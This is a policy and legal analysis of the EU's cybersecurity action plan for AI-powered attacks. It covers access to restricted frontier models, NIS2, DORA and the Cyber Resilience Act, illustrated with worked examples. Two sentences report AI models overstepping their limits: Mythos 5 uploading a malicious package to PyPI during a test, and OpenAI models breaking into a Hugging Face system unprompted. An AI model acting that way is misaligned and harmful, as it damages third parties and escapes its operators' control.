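| Part | Purpose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access criteria | Describe which kinds of organisation should qualify and how to identify them | Providers choosing to apply the criteria |
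| Security criteria | Keep access from creating undue risk | Organisations meeting them and providers trusting the result |
| Access mechanism | Make it simpler for eligible organisations to get a model | Providers using it and someone running it |
| Early notice | Tell Europeans about planned access programmes | Providers sharing their plans |
| Knowledge-sharing | Let organisations with access to the same model learn from each other | The terms of their contracts |
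| Contingency measures | Set out EU-level action if a provider or foreign government cuts off access | The availability of other models |

The European Commission wants criteria for giving EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers access to restricted models. A grid operator would use a model to look for vulnerabilities in its own network. A security company could use one account to protect hundreds of clients, but this would also make it a more attractive target for intruders than the grid operator. Researchers may find new ways to defend systems, but they usually want to publish their results, which a provider may not allow.

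Identifying operators of critical infrastructure should be the easiest part, because national authorities already keep lists of important organisations under NIS2. A provider in San Francisco could use such a list to confirm that an applicant is a Portuguese water company. It would still have to check whether the company's security is good enough. NIS2 requires the company to manage its risks, but being on the list does not prove that it does so well.

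Security conditions have to cover the model's behaviour as well as the people using it. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a misconfigured test. An organisation that lets such a model scan its systems should therefore limit what the model can reach on the internet. It also needs to protect the results, since a criminal could use a list of unrepaired flaws in a hospital network without having access to the model.

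Early notice would fill a gap in the AI Act. A provider's notification under Article 52 can reach the Commission months before a release, but the provider does not have to say which organisations will get the model first. If ENISA knew this a month ahead, it could help eligible organisations prepare their applications and a secure environment. The talks over Mythos suggest that such preparation could save weeks.

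The Commission gives the least detail on contingency measures. A sensible plan would identify a replacement model in advance and test it on the same tasks. Switching to another American provider may not be enough. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. A downloaded model may find fewer flaws, but it is a safer fallback because no provider can switch it off remotely.

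### Joint procurement

Alongside the Blueprint, the Commission will explore with Member States whether they could work together to obtain timely access to frontier AI when it is needed "for general use", including through joint procurement. Under joint procurement, several public bodies would buy access through one contract. The Commission does not say who would take part, which models they would buy or where the money would come from.

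Anthropic was giving Glasswing members credits in 2026, and ENISA's talks dragged on over the nature and scope of access, so money was not the main obstacle. A joint purchase would be more useful once providers sell these models commercially, particularly for small authorities that could not afford much use of an expensive model or get a provider's attention.

A contract would also give the buyers an enforceable claim, which the Blueprint cannot give them. It could require the provider to offer new versions within a set time, give notice before ending the service and help customers move to another model. But the provider would have to agree to sell, and it would probably insist on a clause that excuses it if its own government prohibits the service.

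### Whether wider access makes a model safer

The Commission claims that the Blueprint will complement providers' duty to mitigate systemic risk. In support, it cites Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice, which lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a mitigation. But staging reduces risk by limiting who can use a model, while the Blueprint is supposed to widen access.

Each additional user creates another opportunity for misuse. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Kestrel admits 200 organisations, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one organisation does so in a year is about 18%. With 2,000 organisations, it is about 86%. To admit ten times as many organisations without increasing the overall risk, the developer would need each one to be about ten times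 less likely to lose control of its account. The developer can limit the damage by monitoring use and closing suspicious accounts, but only after an attacker has gained access.

Keeping a model away from attackers only delays them. The Commission expects criminals to gain similar capabilities as open source models catch up. Attackers cannot use flaws that defenders repair before then, but the delay is wasted if defenders do not get a head start. A provider can therefore reduce the overall risk by giving access to organisations that will find and repair many flaws.

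The first few members of a programme probably make the biggest difference. When the maker of a widely used operating system repairs a flaw, it protects customers everywhere, including in Europe, while a bank that scans its own network mainly protects itself. This is a reason to start with a small group made up largely of software companies, many of them American. But American companies have little reason to examine a patient records system used only in Austria, or the control software of a European railway. Article 55(1)(b) concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so the Commission can fairly argue that a provider selling its model in the EU should consider software that might otherwise go unexamined when choosing whom to admit.

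An organisation's ability to repair the flaws it finds matters as much as its ability to keep its account secure. A hospital with two IT staff could use Mythos to find 500 flaws in a weekend and then take a year to repair them. Until then, it would hold a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers could use, and its access to the model would have brought little protection. A security company with the model and enough staff to help with repairs might serve the hospital better.

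The Commission's claim therefore holds for only some applicants. It would be more convincing if the Blueprint prioritised organisations that can repair flaws quickly or protect many others, and did not treat membership of a critical sector as sufficient.

Measure 5.1 supports this approach better than the plan's brief reference suggests. It describes staging, in which a provider can start with vetted users and gradually expand access as it monitors the model's use. Its list of mitigations also includes offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risks from the model. A provider could argue that a model that finds flaws is such a tool when given to defenders. The plan does not mention this example, although the example fits the Blueprint's purpose more closely than staging does.

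### Why Europeans have no right to a model

Under Key Action 2, the Blueprint is to "ensure that European organisations can access such capabilities safely and timely". As non-binding guidance, the Blueprint cannot ensure this, and the AI Act does not oblige providers to accept European customers.

Competition law comes closest to filling the gap. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, which can include putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage by treating them differently from comparable ones. A European security company might complain if its American rivals had Mythos and it did not. It would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, and Anthropic could defend its choice on safety grounds. A hospital would have a weaker case because it does not compete with the organisations to which Anthropic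 gives access in the way a security company does. Either case would take years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

The export controls of June 2026 were a different kind of obstacle because they bound Anthropic under American law. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States (Kahn, 2026). Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Bombach, writing for the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

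A European organisation could have met every criterion in the Blueprint and still lost access that Friday. Some companies, including the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin attributed the difference to the scope of the export rule rather than to the organisations' merits.

After the controls ended on 30 June, Fable 5 became available worldwide again, but Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, remained available only to approved US organisations, as Techzine reported. ENISA waited another ten weeks for access to Mythos 5.

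It is hard to tell how much of that delay was Anthropic's own decision. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the "alignment" of Fable with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A government can influence access through such talks without issuing an order, as the US government also did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Blueprint's contingency measures should apply whenever Europeans lose access, whatever the reason. If they required a formal ban, they might not cover a loss of access caused by an informal request.

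### Separate European and American schemes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned of inconsistent access procedures. Under such procedures, a provider might, for example, have to vet a multinational energy company twice, using different security standards, before the company's engineers in Houston and Rotterdam could use the same model.

The Commission says in the plan that the Blueprint will provide a "European reference framework" and serve as a basis for international cooperation. This is reasonable for Europe, because without common guidance providers could face separate requests from 27 Member States and the EU institutions. One set of criteria would make their work easier, and because the Blueprint is voluntary, a provider could ignore any part that conflicted with American rules.

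The Blueprint does less for transatlantic cooperation, which requires the United States to accept European decisions about who is trustworthy. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" framework for access at their summit in France in June, but had announced no concrete progress by the time the Center wrote its analysis. The Blueprint could help such a framework by using security checks that American authorities recognise, so that organisations vetted in Europe would not have to be vetted again. Europeans would also need the United States to commit to exempting these organisations from future export controls, or at least to giving them time to switch to another model.

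## Duties of critical sectors under NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 requires a European hospital to defend itself against attackers who have a model like Mythos, even if the hospital cannot get one. DORA places much the same duty on banks. The EU adopted both laws on 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their articles do not mention AI-powered attacks.

The laws still cover such attacks because the protection they require depends on the risk. Under Article 21 of NIS2, an organisation must ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risks posed", whether the risk comes from a criminal, a flood or a careless employee. It has to consider the state of the art, the cost, its own size and exposure, and how likely and how severe incidents are. If AI makes attacks more likely, Article 21 requires more protection without needing to be amended.

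Suppose a water company installs fixes 30 days after their release, and attackers used to need 45 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack. The company had 15 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the same routine leaves the company exposed for 27 days and may no longer comply with NIS2.

It is harder to say how fast operators must now install fixes. A small utility does not need the defences of a national grid operator, and an operator may have good reason to test a fix before installing it on equipment that controls a substation. The open wording of NIS2 and DORA has kept them from going out of date, but it leaves a lot to supervisors' judgement.

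### What NIS2 requires

NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations in its 18 sectors. Article 21 lists ten areas that their security measures must cover:

- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- supply chain security
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems, including vulnerability handling
- checks on whether the measures work
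- basic cyber hygiene and training
- cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Vulnerability handling matters most for the action plan, but NIS2 sets no deadline for installing a fix. A 2024 implementing regulation gives more detail for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses. It sets no fixed number of days either, but requires them to test security patches, install them "within a reasonable time" and document their reasons if they decide not to install one.

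The supply chain duty also applies to AI used for cyber defence. An energy company that lets an AI agent scan its network relies on the agent's provider, so it has to consider how secure that provider's products and practices are.

### Incident reports, managers and fines

Under Article 23, organisations must report incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The reports go to the national incident response team or the supervisory authority. DORA has its own deadlines for major incidents in finance:

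| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 24 hours of learning of the incident | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Second | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final | Within one month of the second report | Within one month of the second report |

The September 2027 break-in at the water company, in which criminals used the imaginary model Kestrel, shows how these deadlines fit with the AI Act's. If the company discovers the intrusion at 9:00 on Monday 6 September, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. Kestrel's provider only learns of its model's role on Friday 10 September, so the company's first two reports will probably not mention Kestrel. The final report must give the likely cause, but the company may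 never find out which AI tool the criminals used.

Article 20 of NIS2 requires board members to approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and attend training. They can be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21, and national law sets the details. Matheson's *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland's EU presidency* (2026) advises Irish boards to prepare before their national law defines that liability. The Irish bill provides for disqualifications and daily penalties, according to Copla's *NIS2 directive regulations and implementation in Ireland*, a guide from a compliance company.

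NIS2 divides organisations into "essential" ones, which are mostly large and in the highly critical sectors, and "important" ones. Authorities can inspect essential organisations at any time, but they act against important ones only when they have evidence of non-compliance. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. In serious cases, authorities can also seek to have the chief executive of an essential organisation temporarily banned from the role.

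Member States may exempt public administration from the fines, and the ban on executives does not apply to it. This gap is notable because public administration was the most-targeted critical sector in the year to June 2025, with 38% of incidents, according to ENISA findings cited in The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

### Stricter rules for finance

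Banks are on NIS2's list of critical sectors, but they follow DORA's more specific rules on risk management and incident reporting instead. Financial companies must review their risk management framework at least once a year and after every major incident. Article 13 also requires all but the smallest companies to monitor new technology continuously and keep up with methods for fighting "current or new forms of cyber-attacks". A bank that ignored AI would have trouble showing that it had done so.

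Detailed rules under DORA require most financial companies to scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least weekly. The companies must also set deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for missed ones. DORA does not specify the length of these deadlines, but a supervisor can hold a bank to those the bank has set.

Most financial companies must test their critical systems every year. Those that authorities select for their importance must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems that run the company's essential services. They base their methods on intelligence about groups likely to attack the company, so if those groups use AI, the testers should too. This could be difficult if AI providers do not give European testers access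 to their best models.

AI can also improve a lot in the three years between tests. In the plan, the European Commission cites research suggesting that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone doubles within months. If it doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold between two tests. Supervisors can order more frequent tests, and AI's rapid progress is a good reason to do so.

DORA also covers the technology companies that banks depend on. A bank must keep a register of these suppliers, secure certain rights in its contracts and plan how it could leave a supplier that supports a critical function. A bank that uses an AI model for such a function therefore needs a plan in case it loses the model, as some Europeans did in June 2026. The Blueprint's contingency measures would help, but DORA already requires banks to plan for this.

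The EU's financial supervisory authorities oversee the suppliers most important to the financial sector as a whole. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialised AI developer. The supervisors can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

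### What the plan adds to these duties

The plan's requests to critical sectors range from existing duties to pure advice:

| Request in the plan | What the law already requires | What is only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust risk management to more frequent and larger AI-powered attacks | Measures that match current risks (NIS2); yearly reviews and monitoring of new threats (DORA) | Almost nothing |
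| Patch faster | Vulnerability handling (NIS2); deadlines that each company sets itself (DORA) | A faster pace for everyone |
| Apply basic cyber hygiene and harden systems | Basic hygiene and security appropriate to the risk | Particular techniques, such as zero trust |
| Use available AI tools, including open source models | No duty to use AI | The whole request |
| Consider AI risks in supervision | Effective supervision, which authorities may prioritise by risk | A specific focus on AI |

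Zero trust means that a system checks every user and device each time, even inside the organisation's own network. Recital 89 of NIS2, which is not binding, lists zero trust among basic hygiene practices and encourages organisations to adopt AI "where appropriate".

The recommendation to use AI tools could become harder to ignore. Article 21 of NIS2 refers to the state of the art, so if most hospitals of a certain size start using AI to find flaws, and the tools are cheap and reliable, a hospital without them will need to show that it achieves similar security another way. In 2026, small organisations are probably some way from that point, since they often lack the staff to repair the flaws they already know about.

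NIS2 does not specifically require supervisors to consider AI. But an authority that still accepted 2022 patching times would not be supervising effectively, so the plan's request follows fairly directly from existing law. ENISA's guidance could help national authorities apply similar standards.

The Commission also wants the EU's own institutions to lead by example. They are covered by Regulation 2023/2841 rather than NIS2. The regulation requires each institution, body and agency to manage its cyber risks, assess its security at least every two years and report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours. The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board monitors compliance and can issue warnings and recommend audits, but it cannot impose fines.

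### How the Cybersecurity Reserve works

Many organisations cannot do this work alone. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Cyber Solidarity Act created, was designed to help after a major attack. A hospital, for example, cannot apply for this support itself. A national crisis authority or incident response team must apply on its behalf and must receive an answer within 48 hours. If the request succeeds, specialists from a private firm under EU contract help the hospital contain the attack and recover.

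Some of these services are "pre-committed", meaning the EU pays firms to keep specialists available for a set period. Under Article 14 of the Act, if the services aren't needed for an incident in that period, they convert into preventive work, such as scanning the hospital's network or simulating an attack on it. The European Commission also suggests using the Reserve to scan the open source software that critical infrastructure depends on.

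The arrangement avoids wasting money on unused services, but its scale is small. The Commission gave ENISA €36 million in 2025 to run the Reserve for three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 Member States if divided equally. At €2,000 a day, that would pay for one specialist for roughly a working year, with nothing left for emergencies. Scanning also creates more work for the organisation. The plan mentions only "patching recommendations", so the hospital's own staff would still have to install the fixes.

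### Whether NIS2 covers AI companies

NIS2 does not list AI model development among its 18 sectors, but AI companies can still fall under the directive because of their other activities. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, sell cloud services, which NIS2 covers. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that only offers a model through an API, but recital 33 counts software delivered as a service as a form of cloud computing, so a supervisor could plausibly treat the company as a cloud provider.

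If NIS2 applied, the company would have to protect its systems and report significant incidents in its services. NIS2 would not make it responsible for customers who use the model to attack others, which remains a matter for the AI Act.

Under NIS2, each cloud provider answers to the Member State where it has its main EU establishment. For Google and Microsoft, this is likely to be Ireland, which had not transposed the directive by late August 2026. Delay in one country can therefore weaken supervision of services used across the EU.

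### The countries without a NIS2 law

The action plan depends on implementing existing law, so late transposition is its main weakness. The Record reported that only six Member States had transposed NIS2 by January 2025, three months after the deadline.

The Commission started infringement proceedings on 28 November 2024 by sending formal notices to 23 Member States. In May 2025 it sent a second warning, called a reasoned opinion, to the 19 that were still late. Eleven of those had acted by August 2025, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*. In July 2026, the month of the action plan, the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice. It asked the Court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus daily penalties until that country had fully transposed NIS2.

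The Dutch NIS2 law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers more than 8,000 organisations, according to Digital Government's *NIS2 Directive (Cyberbeveiligingswet, Cbw)*. The court case can't have been the main reason for the law, because the Dutch had started working on it long before the case.

**France** has moved closer to transposing NIS2. In October, parliament again postponed its bill amid a dispute over encryption (Boero, 2026, *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*). The National Assembly passed it on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, but still had to agree on a common text with the Senate. The law would raise the number of organisations with stronger security duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000 (LCP, 2026, *Cybersécurité*), so about 97% of those it would cover do not have these duties yet. Full compliance is expected by the end of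 2028 (Musset, 2026, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*).

Ireland expected to notify its NIS2 law by the end of 2026. The bill was still in the legislative process in late August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law by early December.

**Spain** may be furthest behind. In January 2026 its government had not yet sent a draft NIS2 bill to parliament, according to López-Lapuente and Montilla Castile's *NIS2 Implementation in the EU* (2026). Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) reports that more than 300 pending initiatives lapsed when the legislature ended in the autumn. If the NIS2 bill had reached parliament by then, it will have to start again.

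The threat of penalties has not prevented these delays. The penalty reported in the Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) is small for a national budget. The Record adds that countries rarely pay, because they usually pass the law while the case is under way and the Commission then withdraws the case. One exception came in 2021, when the Court ordered Spain to pay €15 million plus €89,000 a day for failing to transpose a data protection directive.

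Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cautions that Spanish organisations cannot use Spain's delay in transposing NIS2 as a defence, since courts and regulators should interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to avoid trouble later. But the Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a state cannot enforce a directive against a private party before transposing it. Spain therefore cannot fine a private hospital for breaching Article 21 of NIS2, although Spanish law based on the directive's 2016 predecessor still binds some organisations.

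Spanish banks, by contrast, are directly subject to DORA. Moret, González and colleagues (2026) name the central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate as the authorities in charge.

### The amendments proposed in January 2026

In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 to make the directive clearer and easier to comply with. The Commission says they would simplify the rules on which country supervises a company, streamline the collection of data on ransomware attacks, and give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of cross-border organisations. Officials said that unclear rules had contributed to the delays in writing the directive into national law.

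None of these changes is specifically about AI, though better data on ransomware could help authorities notice if AI makes such attacks more common. The amendments do not appear to have been adopted by early December 2026, so organisations still have to follow the 2022 text as their country has transposed it. If Parliament and the Council agree, Member States will have to transpose the amendments too. The Commission proposed giving them 12 months to do so, compared with 21 for NIS2.

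## Security of software and AI products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require software makers to write the security fixes that users such as hospitals need to install, which NIS2 does not. The CRA covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft because they have their own EU rules.

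### What manufacturers must do

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks and design it accordingly. Annex I of the CRA requires, among other things, secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most manufacturers can check their own compliance, but makers of some sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

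The manufacturer must then handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. It must test the product regularly, keep a list of its software components, give outsiders a way to report flaws, and repair those flaws "without delay". Security updates are generally free. Like NIS2, the CRA does not set a number of days for a fix.

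AI makes some of these duties stricter in practice. If a model finds an exploitable flaw the week before launch and the manufacturer learns of it, the flaw is known and the product can't go on sale with it. The CRA also requires "effective and regular" tests. Once an AI tool can scan a product cheaply and reliably, a manufacturer that has never used one will find it harder to defend its testing.

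### Reporting now, repairs from December 2027

The reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. The design and repair duties apply from 11 December 2027, and only to products that reach the market from then on or that the manufacturer substantially modifies later. For now, a manufacturer has to tell the authorities when criminals are exploiting a flaw, but the CRA does not oblige it to repair the flaw. A hospital that bought a program in 2025 and keeps it until 2035 may never benefit from the repair duty.

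Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) points out that the article on penalties does not apply early. On that reading, a manufacturer that fails to report cannot be fined under the CRA until December 2027. This fits the text, but no authority has confirmed it.

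Manufacturers also need technical standards to work from. The first European standard supporting the CRA came out on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*), less than 13 months before the main duties apply. Small firms have the most to do. An ENISA survey in early 2026 found that they were weakest at incident response and at looking after products over their lifetime (European Commission, minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products*, 2026). AI-assisted vulnerability discovery puts the most pressure on these tasks.

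### One flaw in a hospital program

Suppose a company in Munich sells WardPlan, a program that hospitals install on their own servers to allocate beds. WardPlan is an administrative tool, not a medical device, so the CRA applies. On Monday 4 October 2027, a security firm uses the imaginary AI model Kestrel to examine WardPlan and finds a flaw that lets outsiders log in as administrators. The firm tells the company privately.

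The company starts writing a fix, but it does not have to report the vulnerability to anyone. Article 14 covers vulnerabilities only when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" them, and a security firm that tests software in good faith is not a malicious actor.

Attackers find the same flaw before the fix is ready. At 10:00 on Tuesday 19 October, a hospital in Hamburg sends the company logs showing that intruders used the flaw to copy patient data. The company is now aware of active exploitation, and the deadlines start:

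| Step | Deadline | WardPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Wednesday 20 October, 10:00 |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Friday 22 October, 10:00 |
| Fix | None in Article 14 | Released on Thursday 28 October |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Thursday 11 November |

In the early warning, the manufacturer only has to say that a reportable event has occurred and name the countries where the product is on sale, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The second report adds a first assessment of the severity and describes any temporary protection. A workaround can make the final report due earlier, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If the company had told hospitals on 21 October how to block the attack, its final report would have been due on 4 November.

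The company must also inform affected users, while the hospital reports the break-in separately under NIS2.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, such as intruders getting into a company's update server and planting malicious code. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the second report.

The words "malicious actor" make it unclear whether a manufacturer would have to report a flaw that only an AI model had exploited, if nobody had told the model to break in. OpenAI's models broke into a system at Hugging Face in this way in July 2026. The manufacturer will rarely know at first who or what is behind an intrusion, so reporting it is the safer choice. The intrusion may also count as a severe incident, a category that does not depend on anyone's intentions.

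### Whether AI-found flaws will swamp the system

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that AI could uncover so many vulnerabilities that companies would struggle to investigate and report them in time, and that ENISA might struggle to process the reports. This is only partly right, because manufacturers have to report only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. In the WardPlan example, if Kestrel found 10,000 flaws in European products and attackers exploited 1% of them, manufacturers would have to report about 100.

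The US cybersecurity agency CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws gives an idea of how many reports European authorities might receive. It held 1,695 entries on 4 September 2026, including 19 added in the preceding ten days, according to ComplexDiscovery. At that rate, CISA would add about 700 a year. The catalogue misses some exploited flaws, and European authorities will also receive reports of severe incidents, but they could probably handle several times that number.

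The number of reports could still grow sharply for two reasons. AI can help attackers exploit a larger share of existing flaws, and makers must report each newly exploited flaw. A single flaw in a shared software component can also affect hundreds of products, whose makers might each have to report it.

The CRA will also let anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability, whether or not it has been exploited, but ENISA had not opened the channel for these reports by mid-October 2026. Once it does, a researcher with a good AI model could submit hundreds of flaws in a week, which could cause the flood the Center fears. National response teams may deal with mandatory reports first, which should keep the urgent ones from being delayed.

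Repairing the flaws will burden most manufacturers more than reporting them. From December 2027, manufacturers must deal with exploitable flaws in newly sold products even if no one has exploited them, so all of the 10,000 flaws Kestrel found could create work.

### How the reporting platform has worked

Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. The manufacturer chooses the national incident response team responsible for it, usually the one in the country where it takes its security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, and ENISA normally sees the report at the same time.

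ENISA launched the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. Companies cannot connect their own software to the first version, so an employee has to type each report into a web form (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The interface is only in English. A company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again.

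The platform also miscounted one of the deadlines. In mid-October, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that the 72-hour counter showed a date 48 hours after the early warning, instead of 72 hours after the manufacturer became aware of the problem. If WardPlan's maker sent its early warning at 14:00 on 19 October, four hours after learning of the attack, the counter would show a deadline of 14:00 on 21 October, 20 hours too early. The error makes companies hurry but does not make them miss the deadline. ENISA promised to correct it in a later version. It upgraded the platform on 20 October, but its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page mentions only one change, a new way to invite additional users.

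The reports are confidential, and ENISA does not appear to have published how many it has received, so outsiders can't yet check whether the Center's warning has proved correct. The agency's first report on trends is due within two years of the start of the reporting duty, by September 2028, which is late for judging a technology that changes every few months.

Confidentiality matters because the platform holds information about flaws that attackers are exploiting and manufacturers have not yet fixed. In exceptional circumstances, a national team can delay sharing a report with other countries, under conditions that the Commission set in December 2025. External contractors, national teams and CERT-EU tested the platform's security before launch. The security company AISLE (2026) says it also reviewed the platform's code with AI.

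### What Key Action 5 can change without a new law

Under Key Action 5, the Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry are to adapt vulnerability management to AI. This work covers the reporting platform, the European vulnerability database, national disclosure policies and advice on which flaws to fix first.

ENISA maintains the European vulnerability database under Article 12 of NIS2. A hospital, for example, can look up a flaw there to see which products are affected and whether a fix exists. ENISA adds flaws reported under the CRA once they are public and the manufacturer agrees.

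Most of the world identifies flaws by their numbers in CVE, a global system based in the United States. The European Commission therefore wants the European database to work well with other databases. In November 2025 ENISA became a "Root" in the CVE system, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. As a Root, it recruits, trains and supervises European organisations that issue CVE numbers. This should help if AI leads to many more flaws that need numbers.

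NIS2 also requires each Member State to name a response team that can mediate between the person who finds a flaw and the manufacturer. In the plan, the Commission asks Member States to update their disclosure policies for AI-enabled exploitation but does not specify how. AI can justify both shorter and longer disclosure deadlines. Many researchers give a manufacturer about 90 days before they publish a flaw, which is too long if attackers can find it in a week. But a small manufacturer that receives 300 AI-generated reports in one morning may need more than 90 days to fix them all. A good policy might allow less time for flaws that are easy to find and exploit, and ask people who submit many reports to confirm each flaw and, where they can, propose a fix.

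Many improvements need only better software or cooperation, but others need a change in the law:

| Possible change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Let companies' systems file reports automatically | A new version of the platform |
| Accept voluntary reports | A new version of the platform, since the CRA already provides for them |
| Change the format of reports | A Commission implementing act |
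| Adapt disclosure policies to AI | Decisions by Member States |
| Change the 24-hour or 72-hour deadline | An amendment to the CRA |
| Require reports on flaws nobody has exploited | An amendment to the CRA |
| Make manufacturers repair flaws before December 2027 | An amendment to the CRA |
| Let one report satisfy several EU laws | Amendments to each of those laws |

The Commission already proposed the last change in November 2025. Companies could file incident reports under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and some other rules through a single entry point, also run by ENISA. The proposal is part of a broader Digital Omnibus, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted it by early December, so a company may still have to report one attack to several authorities.

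A single entry point would save companies paperwork during an attack but would not shorten a hospital's wait for a fix. Better advice on priorities could shorten that wait, because a manufacturer with 300 flaws to fix and a hospital with 300 updates to install both have to decide where to start.

### Open source software and Key Action 6

Open source software is part of almost every commercial product, but its maintainers are often volunteers. In the plan, the European Commission cites research by the security company Black Duck, which found open source in 98% of codebases and a high-risk or critical vulnerability in about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries.

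The CRA deliberately places few duties on these volunteers. It does not apply to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for, or to free software that its makers do not monetise. Such software remains exempt if its makers accept donations without seeking a profit, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

The CRA sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. From 11 December 2027, a steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in the software's development. Authorities cannot fine stewards. The first published text of the CRA left unclear whether this exemption covered late reports, and a correction in July 2025 confirmed that it does.

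Most of the responsibility falls on companies that build open source software into their products. If WardPlan contains an open source library with a flaw, WardPlan's maker must repair the product, tell the library's maintainers about the flaw, and share any fix it has written. These duties could help open source projects a lot, but not before December 2027.

Key Action 6 offers voluntary help sooner. ENISA is to speed up its mapping of critical open source components, choose some that matter to infrastructure, and match these projects with the campaign's sponsors, which may include energy companies and manufacturers. It will also list AI services that help repair open source software. The pilot was due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and does not appear to have started by early December.

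The campaign will be useful only if sponsors help fix flaws as well as find them. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings gains little from a tool that finds another 200 flaws, and would benefit far more from an engineer who spends three months checking the findings and writing fixes.

Industry is building similar schemes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena and Project Lightwell (IBM, Red Hat and Palo Alto Networks), and recommends that the EU connect its campaign to them. Coordination makes sense because the same libraries run in Europe and America, and without it two teams could spend weeks on the same flaw. ENISA could concentrate on components that matter mainly in Europe.

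More permanent support depends on later decisions. The Commission plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument under the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, and will use the campaign's results to design it. It is also preparing voluntary security attestations under Article 25 of the CRA. With these, manufacturers could avoid each having to check the same component.

### When AI is a product

The CRA does not treat AI as a special category. What matters is how the AI reaches the customer:

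| Form of the AI | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| A program that runs on the customer's own computers | Yes |
| An app that relies on its maker's own model in the cloud | Yes, including the part in the cloud |
| A product that uses another company's model through an API | To the product, but probably not to the model |
| A chatbot available only on a website | Generally no, though NIS2 may apply to the company |
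| A free model for download that its developer does not monetise | Generally no |

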